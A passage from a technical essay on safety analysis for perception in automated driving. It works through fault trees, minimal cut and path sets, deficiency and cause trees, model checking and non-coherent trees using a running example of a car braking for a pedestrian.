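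The threshold for W is the stopping distance of 18 m. The event w occurs if fog or spray hides the pedestrian from both sensors until the car is less than 18 m away. Fog that hides the pedestrian until the car is 25 m away does not count as w, but it leaves only 6 useful frames.

K matters to both channels if the camera and lidar share a mount and the software uses one set of angles for both. If the mount has twisted sideways by 3 degrees, a pedestrian 40 m ahead appears about 2.1 m to one side, and the shift is still 1.0 m in the sixteenth frame, at 19 m. A 1.8 m wide car's path extends 0.9 m either side of the centre, so a person standing in the middle of the path appears to be beside it in every frame that counts. The car doesn't brake, even though both networks have detected the person. With an error of 2 degrees, the reported position moves back into the path at about 26 m, in time to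 stop. But someone standing nearer the edge could still appear to be outside the path, so the tolerance has to be well below 2 degrees.

The monitor checks the raw data from both sensors. It can detect when the images are too dark, when the lidar gets too few returns from the whole scene, or when fixed objects seem to drift sideways while the car drives straight. It then slows the car to a speed at which it could stop within the distance its sensors reliably cover. "In time" means early enough for slowing down to prevent the collision.

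M therefore guards against violations of C2, W and K, but not of C1 or L1, because the inputs that violate those two look ordinary. A sharp daylight image of a crouching person has normal brightness and contrast, so the monitor does not flag it.

### Deficiency trees

The most developed notation for trees of this kind comes from Marc Zeller of Siemens. Such a notation is clearly needed, since functional insufficiencies accounted for 69 per cent of the disengagements in figures cited by *The Safety Shell* (2023), and faults for 14 per cent. Disengagements are the moments in supervised test drives when the automated system stops driving.

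Zeller's starting point is the component fault tree, in which each component has its own small tree and the analyst joins the small trees along the connections in the design. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, sets the older form beside his extension, the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree:

$$\text{CFT} = (IFM, OFM, B, G, SubCFT, C)$$

$$\text{CFDT} = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C')$$

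IFM is the set of failure modes that enter a component from its neighbours, and OFM is the set that leave it for others. B is the set of basic events, G the gates, and C the connections between all of these. The "Sub" entries are smaller components that a component may contain. The new entries are D, a set of deficiencies, and M, a set of measures against failures or deficiencies. (In the braking example, M is a single assumption instead.) A deficiency is a functional insufficiency combined with the condition that triggers it. In the braking example, c1 is a deficiency, while w is only a triggering condition.

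A patent on the notation, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives a sample component. A hardware failure and a deficiency of the learning algorithm meet in an OR gate. An AND gate then joins the result to a measure, runtime robustness detection. If f is the failure, d the deficiency and m the event that the measure doesn't work, the component produces a bad output when

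$$(f + d)\cdot m$$

This is right only if the measure catches both f and d. For the camera channel, the correct expression is c1 + c2·m, because the monitor can't catch c1. The analogous expression, (c1 + c2)·m, puts the monitor's gate one level too high, so the tree leaves out the pedestrians the monitor can't help.

The patent also counts changes to the training data as measures. If the network misreads stop signs, it suggests adding more images of them or installing a second camera. The camera can appear in the tree because it can succeed or fail in an encounter, but the added images can't, since retraining on them produces a different network in which d is less probable. The analyst should account for the images by changing the probability of d without changing the gates.

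Zeller's case study is a toy vehicle called the PANORover. *PANORover*, by Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, describes the 2021 version. A person drives it by remote control, but the rover automatically brakes or slows down for obstacles and traffic signs, overriding the driver when necessary. Three infrared sensors at the front and three at the back measure distance, and a neural network interprets images from the front camera. Software merges the two sources, and a planner selects the response. Two control units share the work. In Zeller's later presentation, ultrasonic sensors measure distance and the network detects pedestrians.

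Zeller analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, by building a fault tree element for every component from the motors back to the sensors. He put these elements in the engineers' own model of the rover's architecture. According to Zeller, this made it easier for safety experts and system engineers to talk to each other and for different experts to write different elements, and the minimal cut sets showed where a countermeasure was missing. The analysis was qualitative, and a demonstration on one small rover is modest evidence that the method would work for a car in traffic.

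Zeller leaves open whether it is always right to merge an insufficiency and its trigger into one deficiency. Merging can be wrong when two networks share a trigger. If the analyst writes "the camera network fails in fog" and "the lidar network fails in fog" as two deficiencies, the same fog appears in the tree as two separate events, which is the same mistake as counting the pumps' shared power supply twice. This is why W is a separate assumption in the braking example. The patent provides for "common cause deficiencies", but the analyst still has to spot them. Zeller also lists as an open point that different driving scenarios bring different hazards, and a tree that covers several top events soon becomes complicated.

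The most serious gap is that nobody had a method for finding the probability of a deficiency. The notation has a place for these probabilities, and the patent says that analysts can assign them and calculate the hazard with the usual algorithms. However, Zeller's slides say that no approach for quantifying deficiencies is available yet, and suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of dependent probabilities, as a possible way forward.

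### Cause trees

According to Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, ISO 21448 recommends cause tree analysis, an adaptation of fault tree analysis, along with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur and a method for finding unsafe control actions. *AV-SLAF* (2025) applied cause trees to autonomous port vehicles and produced a partial tree for their planning and control software.

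The standard's vocabulary already fits minimal cut sets. ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. In one of its examples, a car steers itself on the motorway while a camera checks that the driver is watching. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another makes the driver camera fail, and the driver is inattentive. These three events form a minimal cut set because harm requires all three. The standard is less helpful on numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for suggesting that a vehicle's risk target be broken down into performance targets for components while staying vague about how.

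Gansch and colleagues tested a fault tree whose basic events are all triggering conditions. Their example has two sensors and uses invented but plausible data. The first sensor can fail when the object is small or occluded (something blocks the view). The second fails only when traffic is dense and the object is far away. They then modelled the same system as a Bayesian network, in which sensors can also miss objects under good conditions and dense traffic makes occlusion more likely.

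For each condition, they calculated how many times less likely a missed object would be if the condition never occurred. For dense traffic, the Bayesian network gave a factor of 3.6. The fault tree gave infinity, because its top event couldn't happen without dense traffic. But in the Bayesian network, the second sensor missed 0.3 per cent of nearby objects even in light traffic.

An analyst who trusted that fault tree would declare the hazard excluded on every quiet road, because the tree treats a list of known triggers as a list of all causes. C1 and L1 avoid this error because they concern whether the network detects the person, whatever the reason. If the network misses someone standing in plain view in good light, c1 has occurred even though nobody can name the trigger. Known triggers are still useful below c1 for choosing which pedestrians to test.

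### Fuzzy cause trees

In *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*, Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025) object to yes-or-no events. They argue that fault trees and Bayesian networks both struggle with the interrelated conditions that affect perception, and they replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Analysts can describe conditions in ordinary words such as "heavy fog". *Fuzzy Cause Tree*, a page by the method's developer, Fraunhofer IKS, recommends combining the trees with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn conditions. The results rank the factors by influence and suggest where to intervene.

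Suppose the visibility is 60 m, which the analyst rates as "heavy fog" to degree 0.3, and the pedestrian is a child, who counts as "small" to degree 0.8. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, an AND gate outputs the smallest of its input values and an OR gate the largest, so "heavy fog and a small pedestrian" is true to degree 0.3. This describes the encounter better than a rule under which fog is heavy at 50 m but not at 51 m.

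But a degree of 0.3 is not the probability that the network misses the child, and analysts can't compare it with a risk target until test data connect degrees of fog to rates of missed pedestrians. They also can't determine from it whether an assumption has been violated, so they still have to choose a threshold to obtain minimal cut sets. The 18 m threshold in W is at least based on the car's brakes rather than on a subjective judgment of heavy fog.

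## Computing the cut sets and reading off what must hold

The braking car's fault tree has six basic events. The camera network may fail to detect this pedestrian (c1), the lidar network may fail to detect them (l1), the light may be unfamiliar to the camera network (c2), fog or spray may blind both sensors (w), the calibration may be off (k), and the monitor may fail to flag degraded input (m). These events have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the minimal cut sets condense the dangerous ones into a short list.

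### The tree for the braking car

Apart from faults in the controller and brakes, the failure to brake in time has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate. Either both channels miss the person, or both detect the person but report the wrong position because the shared mount has twisted.

The camera channel misses the person if c1 occurs, if c2 occurs and the monitor fails, or if w occurs and the monitor fails. The lidar channel misses the person if l1 occurs, or if w occurs and the monitor fails. A calibration error also does harm only if the monitor fails. This gives

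$$T = (c_1 + c_2\cdot m + w\cdot m)\cdot(l_1 + w\cdot m) + k\cdot m$$

The event m appears four times and w twice. Like the power supply in the pump example, each is a single event wherever it appears. (An analyst could also write k·m under each channel. The algebra gives the same result.)

Multiplying out the brackets and removing repeated letters gives seven terms:

$$T = c_1 l_1 + c_1 w m + c_2 l_1 m + c_2 w m + l_1 w m + w m + k m$$

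Three of them, c1·w·m, c2·w·m and l1·w·m, contain the smaller term w·m, so the analyst strikes them out:

$$T = c_1 l_1 + w m + k m + c_2 l_1 m$$

| Minimal cut set | An encounter in which it occurs |
|---|---|
| {c1, l1} | By day, a small person in dark clothing crouches in the road. The camera network does not recognise the posture, and the lidar gets too few returns. |
| {w, m} | The car enters thick fog, and the monitor does not slow it down. |
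| {k, m} | A knock has twisted the sensor mount, and the monitor does not notice that fixed objects drift sideways. |
| {c2, l1, m} | On an unlit road, the camera images are too dark, the lidar network misses the person, and the monitor does not flag the darkness. |

Of the 64 combinations, 35 produce the hazard, and each of those contains at least one of these four sets. Every set has at least two members, so none of the six events is a single point of failure.

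The monitor appears in every set except {c1, l1}. If the analyst misplaced the monitor's gate, as in (c1 + c2)·m, that set would become {c1, l1, m}. Every set would then contain m, and they would conclude that a working monitor excludes the hazard by itself.

The last set can occur without a collision, because the tree counts unfamiliar light as a certain miss by the camera.

### Which assumptions must hold

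To exclude the hazard, at least one assumption in each cut set must hold. With capital letters for assumptions that hold,

$$T' = (C_1 + L_1)(W + M)(K + M)(C_2 + L_1 + M)$$

The second and third brackets multiply to M + W·K, and the first and fourth to L1 + C1·C2 + C1·M. Multiplying these together and striking out the larger terms gives

$$T' = M C_1 + M L_1 + L_1 W K + C_1 C_2 W K$$

So there are four minimal path sets:

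| Minimal path set | Why the car brakes in time |
|---|---|
| {M, C1} | The monitor deals with bad light, fog and a twisted mount, and the camera network detects this person. |
| {M, L1} | The monitor does the same, and the lidar network detects this person. |
| {L1, W, K} | The air is clear, the calibration is good, and the lidar network detects the person. The monitor may have failed. |
| {C1, C2, W, K} | The same, except that the camera network detects the person, which also requires familiar light. |

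No assumption appears in all four of these sets, so no single assumption is necessary to exclude the hazard. But every set contains C1 or L1, so at least one network has to detect the person in front of the car, however good the monitor is.

The hazard does not occur in an encounter if all the assumptions in at least one path set hold. The set can differ between encounters. A car may be safe on a clear night because of {L1, W, K} and safe in fog because of {M, C1}. The maker therefore has to show that, in every encounter, all the assumptions in at least one of the four sets hold, but not that the monitor always works or that the lidar network detects everyone.

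### Why each list determines the other

A hitting set of a list of sets is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the list. The minimal path sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets.

If a set of assumptions P shares no member with some cut set, then every event in that cut set can occur while all the assumptions in P hold. The hazard then follows, so P does not exclude it.

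Suppose P shares a member with every minimal cut set, and all the assumptions in P hold. If the hazard occurred anyway, the violations in that encounter would form a cut set. Dropping unnecessary violations one at a time would leave a minimal cut set, which must share an assumption with P. That assumption would both hold and be violated, which is impossible. So P excludes the hazard, and the minimal sets with this property are the minimal path sets.

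The minimal hitting sets of the path sets are the original cut sets, so the analyst can check a hand calculation by reversing it. For example, the cut set {c2, l1, m} has a member in each of the four path sets, and removing any event leaves at least one path set without a member.

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) traces the use of this duality to Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. Reiter wanted to find the broken components of a device from its behaviour. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did. At least one component in each conflict must be broken, so the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

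The same relationship appears in programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of conditions that can't all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. Suppose an analyst gives such a program the tree, the statement "the hazard occurs", and the six assumptions. If the tree and the statement are held fixed, the assumptions in each minimal unsatisfiable core form a path set. The cut sets are the minimal groups of assumptions that the analyst must drop to remove every contradiction.

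### The same question about security protocols

Mittal and Thakkar developed their method for security protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that let parties identify each other or share secrets. Programs called verifiers can check whether a protocol meets a goal under given assumptions, but they don't report which of those assumptions the goal needs. Mittal and Thakkar treat the failure of an assumption as a basic event, so minimal attacks correspond to minimal cut sets and the weakest sufficient assumptions to minimal path sets.

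In their first example, B sends A a number, and A returns it signed, together with both their names. B wants to be sure that A has just replied. There are three candidate assumptions: A's key is secret, B's key is secret, and the number is fresh, meaning nobody has used it before. An attacker who has A's key can forge the reply, and one who recorded an old reply can replay it if the number repeats. A's key must therefore be secret and the number must be fresh, but B's key doesn't have to be secret.

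In a variant, A encrypts the reply with one shared key and then with another. A forger needs both keys, so keeping either one secret stops the forgery, and there are two smallest sufficient sets of assumptions instead of one. Mittal and Thakkar prove that there is a single smallest sufficient set exactly when each minimal attack has exactly one assumption that can stop it. For a fault tree, this means there is a single minimal path set only if every minimal cut set is a single point of failure. The braking car has several minimal path sets because it has redundancy, and any design without single points of failure will also have alternative sets of assumptions that are each enough to exclude the hazard.

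Their algorithm, which is essentially Reiter's, does not need the cut sets in advance. It picks a set of assumptions and uses the verifier to check whether an attack is still possible. If so, it records the set of assumptions that would have stopped the attack, computes the minimal hitting sets of all the sets recorded so far, and tests those. For the braking car, with the tree in place of the verifier, the failed tests could run as follows.

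| Assumptions tested | Violations that still cause the hazard | Next candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | c1, l1 | {C1}, {L1} |
| {C1} | w, m | {C1, W}, {C1, M}, {L1, W}, {L1, M} |
| {C1, W} | k, m | {C1, M}, {L1, M}, {C1, W, K}, {L1, W, K} |
| {C1, W, K} | c2, l1, m | {C1, M}, {L1, M}, {L1, W, K}, {C1, C2, W, K} |

All four remaining candidates pass, so the search takes eight tests instead of 64. In general, if each counterexample found is minimal, the number of tests is at most the number of minimal cut sets plus the number of minimal path sets. Mittal and Thakkar ran the algorithm on 18 goals across ten protocols, and its answers matched those from testing every combination.

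The lists themselves can still be very long. Twenty cut sets of two events each, with no event in common, have 2²⁰ path sets, or about a million. Deciding whether some set of at most k assumptions is sufficient is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Sometimes even all the listed assumptions together are not enough to exclude the hazard. An early version of a public-key extension to the login system Kerberos had a flaw that let an attacker in without stealing an honest party's key or replaying an old message. The algorithm correctly found that no combination of the listed assumptions would stop the attack. For the car, the equivalent would be a collision that occurred while all six assumptions held. More evidence for them would not help, and the engineers would have to change the design or add assumptions to the list.

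The logic used for protocols also applies to perception, but the protocol verifier can't be reused. A protocol's rules determine which attacks are possible, whereas an analyst has to write the fault tree for a car. Running the algorithm against a driving simulator would avoid that, but a simulator can miss a possible collision. Mittal and Thakkar had a similar problem with one of their verifiers, which searches only a limited number of sessions. When they allowed two sessions per role instead of one, four of six answers changed, and some assumptions that had looked sufficient no longer were.

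### Algorithms for larger trees

The hand calculation is a form of top-down expansion. A program starts with one row that contains the top event. It replaces an OR gate with several rows, one for each input, and an AND gate with all its inputs in the same row. When only basic events remain, it deletes every row that contains all the events of a smaller row. Before this deletion, the number of rows can be very large. An AND gate above ten OR gates with five inputs each produces 5¹⁰ rows, almost ten million. Programs can discard rows above a chosen length, but they then lose the larger cut sets.

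A binary decision diagram avoids writing out all those rows. It is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, in a fixed order, and it stores identical parts only once. For the braking car, suppose the first question is whether m has occurred. If not, only c1·l1 can cause the hazard. If it has, any of w, k, l1·c1 and l1·c2 can. Adding m to each of these four gives {w, m}, {k, m}, {c1, l1, m} and {c2, l1, m}. The third contains {c1, l1}, which the "no" branch already supplied, so the algorithm removes it, leaving the four minimal cut sets. This step relies on the tree being coherent.

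The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. The braking car's diagram has 8 questions with the order m, w, k, l1, c1, c2 and 12 with the order c1, c2, w, k, l1, m. In large trees, a poor order can keep the calculation from finishing.

Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, tested the method on 215 fault trees, with limits of 5 minutes and 30 GB of memory. Trees for fire sprinklers, railway stations and a shipping lock took less than a second. The hardest trees were among those generated randomly, some with 500 basic events, and those from a standard benchmark set, with up to 1,567. Some diagrams had more than a million nodes, and some runs ran out of time or memory. One tree could be solved with one order of questions but not with another. Using 16 processor cores instead of one made little difference to most run times. Computing the probability of the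 top event was much faster than listing the cut sets, because the program calculates it directly from the diagram.

An analyst who needs only the most probable cut set can use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every hard condition while minimizing the total penalty for breaking soft ones. Here the hard condition is that the top event occurs, and each assumption is a soft condition with penalty −ln p, where p is the probability that it is violated. Minimizing the sum of these penalties maximizes the product of the probabilities, which equals the probability of the cut set only if its events are independent. To find the next most probable set, the analyst forbids the first and runs the solver again. This problem is also NP-hard in the worst case.

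The same search can look for the cheapest path set if the penalties represent the cost of relying on each assumption. Mittal and Thakkar prefer to compute all the path sets once, so that designers can choose or change the costs later. That seems sensible for a car, where nobody knows early on how much it will cost to test each assumption, but it is feasible only if there are few path sets.

### Cut sets from a model of the system

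Model checking can find cut sets without a fault tree. A model checker is a program that explores every possible behaviour of a finite model. The analyst adds basic events that may occur to the model, and the program looks for behaviours that violate a safety property. The basic events in such a behaviour form a cut set.

Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, applied this to the hydraulics of the Airbus A320. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and the safety property required at least two to stay on once all three were running. With 11 possible failures, including engine and pump failures, they found 21 minimal cut sets: 5 with two events, 10 with three and 6 with four.

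Two search strategies were compared on a notebook computer. The first accepted any dangerous behaviour and then checked whether a smaller set of failures would also cause one, which took 65 minutes. The second looked for all sets with one event, then all with two, and so on, excluding each set once it was found. Any new set was therefore minimal without a separate check, and the analysis took 13 minutes. An earlier method took about 4 hours on the same computer, and the analyst had to rewrite the property by hand after each discovery.

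The top event can be a sequence of states instead of a single one. This suits perception, because a persistent miss can't be identified from a single frame. For the braking car, the model would contain the controller and the car's motion, and it would treat the network's misses as events that may happen at any time. The model has to be finite, so distances and speeds need to be divided into steps. If the steps are too coarse, the program may report cut sets that the real car doesn't have, or omit some that it does.

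### The assumptions that a proof used

All the methods so far look for ways to reach the hazard. An analyst who already has a proof that the hazard cannot occur can instead identify which assumptions the proof needed.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes a system as a list of conditions on how it moves from one state to the next. An inductive validity core is a subset of those conditions from which the safety property still follows. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough. In the paper's example, a program combines an input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total is never negative, however the program combines the two numbers, so the rule for combining them is not in the minimal core.

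If the perception assumptions are the conditions that may be dropped, a minimal core is a minimal path set. The simplest algorithm removes one condition at a time, tries to prove the property again, and puts the condition back if the proof fails. For the braking car, this takes six proof attempts. Trying to remove the assumptions in the order C1, C2, L1, W, K, M leaves {L1, M}. Moving M to the front of that order leaves {L1, W, K}. Both results are correct, but finding one does not show that the other exists. Ghassabani and colleagues also note that minimal cores need not be unique.

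Repeating the proof for every condition can be slow, and for some systems an attempt may never finish, even if the original proof was easy. A faster algorithm reuses the original proof. It removes intermediate results the proof did not need, then uses a logic solver to find an unsatisfiable core of what is left. The resulting set may be slightly larger than the minimum.

A core can also reveal a mistake in the model. If a proof that the car always brakes in time needed neither C1 nor L1, the analyst should suspect the model, since the car can't brake for a person whom neither network detects. Perhaps the model never puts a pedestrian in the road. Ghassabani and colleagues warn more generally that if a property holds without large parts of the model, the property may be weaker than intended or the model may be wrong.

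### Cut sets and the causes of a crash

After a crash, investigators want to know what caused it, and the cut sets don't fully determine that. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) relates cut sets to causes using Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which tests whether an event was a cause by considering what would have happened if some events had been different. The theory has three versions. For a coherent fault tree whose top event has occurred, the paper reduces them to the following conditions.

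- **Original definition.** A cause is a single event that occurred. There must be a path from it up to the top event on which every event occurred, and no AND gate on that path may share an input with an OR gate on it.
- **Updated definition.** The same conditions apply, and the top event must still occur if every other input to the OR gates on the path is switched off.
- **Modified definition.** A cause is a smallest set of events that occurred and without which the top event would not have occurred. (This form of the condition covers basic events only.)

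Under the first two definitions, a cut set with several members is never a cause, because causes are single events. But if all the events in a minimal cut set have occurred, each of them is a cause. The converse holds if no event feeds more than one gate, or if the tree has one AND gate for each minimal cut set and a single OR gate above them. In other trees, an event can be a cause even though no minimal cut set containing it has occurred.

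The braking car's tree is one of those. Suppose the car hits someone in thick fog after the monitor has failed, and the person was crouching in a way the camera network would have missed even in clear air. The events c1, w and m have all occurred, but {w, m} is the only minimal cut set whose events have all occurred. Applying the three definitions gives different answers about c1, depending on how the analyst drew the tree.

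| Drawing of the tree | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel has its own gate for w·m | c1, w, m | c1, w, m | {w}, {m} |
| Both channels share one gate for w·m | c1, w, m | w, m | {w}, {m} |
| One AND gate for each minimal cut set | w, m | w, m | {w}, {m} |

All three drawings have the same cut sets, so for most purposes an analyst would treat them as the same tree. Caltais and colleagues regard the difference as an advantage, because the gates between the basic events and the top event represent real events that might occur for reasons the analyst overlooked. That argument has some force for perception, where the list of causes is probably incomplete. Still, it is awkward if the camera network's share of the blame depends on whether someone drew one gate or two.

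The modified definition is the most useful for deciding what would have prevented the crash. It gives the same answer for every drawing, and that answer is correct here. A better camera network would not have helped, because the fog hid the person from both sensors. A program can also check quickly whether a given set of basic events is a cause under this definition, whereas the same check is NP-complete for the other two.

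The modified causes are also hitting sets, but of the minimal cut sets that actually occurred. If l1 had also been violated in the same crash, both {c1, l1} and {w, m} would have occurred. The causes would then be {c1, w}, {c1, m}, {l1, w} and {l1, m}, and correcting only one of the four violations would not have saved the pedestrian.

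## Where the logic of the tree fails for neural components

In the braking car's tree, which has only AND and OR gates, every event either happens or doesn't, another violation never prevents the hazard, and the order of violations doesn't matter. Andow (1980), in *Difficulties in Fault-Tree Synthesis for Process Plant*, concluded that fault trees mainly suit systems whose parts have only two states and in which time can be ignored, and that no published algorithm always produced a satisfactory tree for a control loop. A neural network in such a loop makes errors that vary in size and sometimes offset each other, so the list of cut sets can be wrong even before probabilities are assigned.

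### Errors that cancel

The controller in the running example brakes at the first detection. Suppose a designer wants to avoid hard braking for people who are still far away. The new controller divides the estimated distance by the estimated closing speed and brakes when the result, the time to collision, falls to 2.0 seconds. The car has only a camera and approaches a standing pedestrian at 15 m/s, so it should start braking at 30 m. On a damp road the car slows at 5.2 m/s² after the usual delay of 0.3 seconds, so it needs 26.1 m to stop.

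If the network overestimates the distance by 25 per cent, it reports 37.5 m when the true distance is 30 m. The controller calculates 2.5 seconds to impact and doesn't brake until the true distance is 24 m, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. But if the network also overestimates the speed by 25 per cent, the controller divides 37.5 m by 18.75 m/s, gets 2.0 seconds and brakes on time.

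| Distance estimate | Speed estimate | Controller brakes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30 m | Car stops |
| 25% too high | Correct | 24 m | Collision |
| Correct | 25% too high | 37.5 m | Car stops early |
| 25% too high | 25% too high | 30 m | Car stops |

The distance and speed errors may match because the software works out the speed from successive distance estimates, so a constant percentage error in the distance carries over to the speed. If a team later removes the speed error, by retraining or by adding a radar, it creates a hazard that the car did not have before.

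Let d be the event that the distance is 25 per cent too high, and s the same for the speed. The hazard is

$$T = d\cdot s'$$

Caltais and colleagues define a coherent tree as one in which adding failures to a cut set always gives another cut set. This tree is not coherent, because d alone causes a collision but d and s together do not. The analyst therefore has to replace minimal cut sets with prime implicants, which may also contain assumptions that hold. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews define prime implicants in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams* as combinations of working or failed conditions that are necessary and sufficient for system failure. The car's only prime implicant is {d, s'}, in which the distance assumption is violated and the speed assumption holds.

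Negating the formula gives T' = d' + s, so either an accurate distance or an overestimated speed excludes the hazard. A safety case should not depend on the second condition, because retraining may remove the overestimate.

Ordinary simplification can miss prime implicants. In an example from Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, cars A and B approach a red light one behind the other while car C crosses on green. If A stops and B doesn't, B runs into A. If A doesn't stop and C keeps going, A hits C. It follows that if B doesn't stop and C keeps going, there is a crash whatever A does. The consensus law supplies such hidden combinations:

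$$x\cdot y + x'\cdot z = x\cdot y + x'\cdot z + y\cdot z$$

An ordinary binary decision diagram doesn't show them either, because its "no" branch for an event can mean that the event's absence helps cause the accident or that the event is irrelevant.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, doubts that every hidden combination deserves attention. In his example, gas leaks from a pipe. If an isolation valve sticks open, gas can reach an ignition source beyond it. If the valve closes and a relief valve then fails, pressure bursts the pipe near another ignition source. The consensus law adds the combination "leak, relief valve fails, first source ignites". Jahanian accepts this as valid mathematics but not as a real accident scenario, because the isolation valve has already closed or stuck by the time the relief valve matters.

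A common shortcut, the coherent approximation, deletes every "holds" condition on the grounds that failures are rare. With all failure probabilities at 0.05, it raises the calculated probability of an explosion in Jahanian's example only from 0.0025 to about 0.0026. For the car, it reduces {d, s'} to {d}. This is conservative, since engineers who follow it would fix the distance estimate. But it no longer shows that fixing only the speed estimate can make the hazard more likely, and it greatly overstates the present risk if the two errors nearly always occur together.

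Engineers have long argued about whether to model such cases. *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (Sharvia and Papadopoulos, 2008) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook excluded failures that happen to prevent an accident, on the grounds that they are very unlikely, and that others saw them as a sign of poor design. The paper argues that the extra conditions can guide repairs. Suppose an accident happens when A and B fail while C works. If all three have failed, engineers should repair C last. For the car, this means correcting the distance before the speed, or both together. Inagaki and Henley (1980) also warned that repairing a component can make a non-coherent system fail. *Synthesis of Fault Trees* (Locks, 1979) examined a disputed fault tree for a nitric acid cooling process and found that as the components became more reliable, the subsystem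 first became less reliable, then more reliable.

The objection that such cases are rare is weaker for learned components. Engineers may tune one component to the errors of another, and *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes how correcting those errors later can cause new ones. In the image-captioning system it studied, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people corrected the list, the caption became worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

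Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found a similar effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a stereo camera. They improved the network that estimates disparity, the shift between the left and right images used to calculate distance. Its test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but the average precision of one car detector that used its output also fell, from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining. This was probably because the new network did better on nearby points but worse on distant ones, and most cars were fairly far away, rather than because of cancelling errors. Wu and colleagues showed cancelling errors only in a constructed example, so their experiment supports the general warning that improving a component can make the system worse more than it supports this particular mechanism.

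An analyst can look for cancelling errors with a method like that of Nushi and colleagues, who had people correct one component's output and then ran the rest of the system on it. For the car, the analyst replaces the estimated speed with the true speed and reruns the controller. If the car then does worse, the tree is not coherent. A complete check has to correct each violation against every combination of the others, which takes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons for n assumptions, or 4 for this car's two assumptions and 192 for six. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) counts 18 learned models in Baidu's driving system Apollo, and even one assumption per model would require about 2.4 million comparisons.

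The simplest repair is often to merge the entangled assumptions into one. For example, "The estimated time to collision is at most 15 per cent too high" covers both estimates and makes the tree coherent again. But if the merged assumption is violated, the engineers can't tell from the violation which estimate to correct.

### Small errors that add up

The 15 per cent limit comes from the stopping distance. If the estimated time to collision is 15 per cent too high, the controller brakes at 30/1.15 = 26.1 m, the last point at which the car can stop.

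Suppose the analyst instead keeps two assumptions: the estimated distance is at most 10 per cent too high, and the estimated speed is at most 10 per cent too low. In one encounter the distance estimate is 8 per cent too high and the speed estimate is 8 per cent too low, so both assumptions hold. The estimated time to collision is 1.08/0.92 = 1.17 times the true value, so the controller brakes at 25.6 m and the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. No basic event has occurred, so no cut set accounts for the collision.

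The analyst has to derive the two limits together. If a is the permitted overestimate of distance and b the permitted underestimate of speed, then

$$\frac{1+a}{1-b} \le 1.15$$

If the distance and speed errors have equal limits, each limit must be just under 7 per cent. If a radar measures the speed to within 2 per cent, the distance estimate can be 12 per cent too high. For a controller that makes many decisions, the weakest assumption on perception can supply the joint limits. Under any fixed division of the allowed error between distance and speed, some harmless errors also count as violations. With limits of 7 per cent, a distance estimate that is 10 per cent too high is a violation, even if the speed estimate is exact and the car stops in time.

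If a simulation ends in a collision while every assumption holds, the limits are badly chosen. Testing one limit at a time won't reveal this. The controller brakes early enough when only one error is at its limit, at 27.3 m for the 10 per cent distance error and at 27 m for the speed error. With both at their limits, it brakes at 24.5 m, which is too late. The test therefore has to push all the errors to their limits at once, in the direction that delays braking.

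Control engineers often represent perception error as a number instead of applying a threshold. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models perception output as the true state plus an error, which can be random jumps, noise or a bounded bias. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections and noise in the same way. Missed detections suit a fault tree because they either happen or don't, and a bounded bias suits an assumption with a limit. Noise is harder to fit into the tree because an error in one frame can exceed the limit without affecting the car.

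### Order and time

The example now includes a tracker, which creates a record of a person after three consecutive detections and deletes it after nine consecutive misses. The car covers 1.5 m between frames, and the pedestrian comes into view at 39 m. The network detects the pedestrian in three of the ten frames from 39 m to 25.5 m.

Both encounters contain seven misses, but only the one in which the misses come first ends in a collision. When the detections come first, the tracker has a record by 36 m. It carries the pedestrian's position through the seven misses, and the controller brakes at 30 m. When the misses come first, the tracker has no record until 25.5 m, which is too late to avoid the collision.

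The order in which assumptions are violated also matters for the original braking car. If fog arrives and the monitor slows the car, the monitor can fail a minute later without causing harm. If it fails first, nothing slows the car when the fog arrives. The cut set {w, m} is correct only because M requires the monitor to flag degraded input "in time", which accounts for the order. The tracker assumption can be fixed the same way, by requiring that "a record of the pedestrian exists by the time the car is 26.1 m away". If two logged encounters have the same violations but different outcomes, the analysis may be missing an order.

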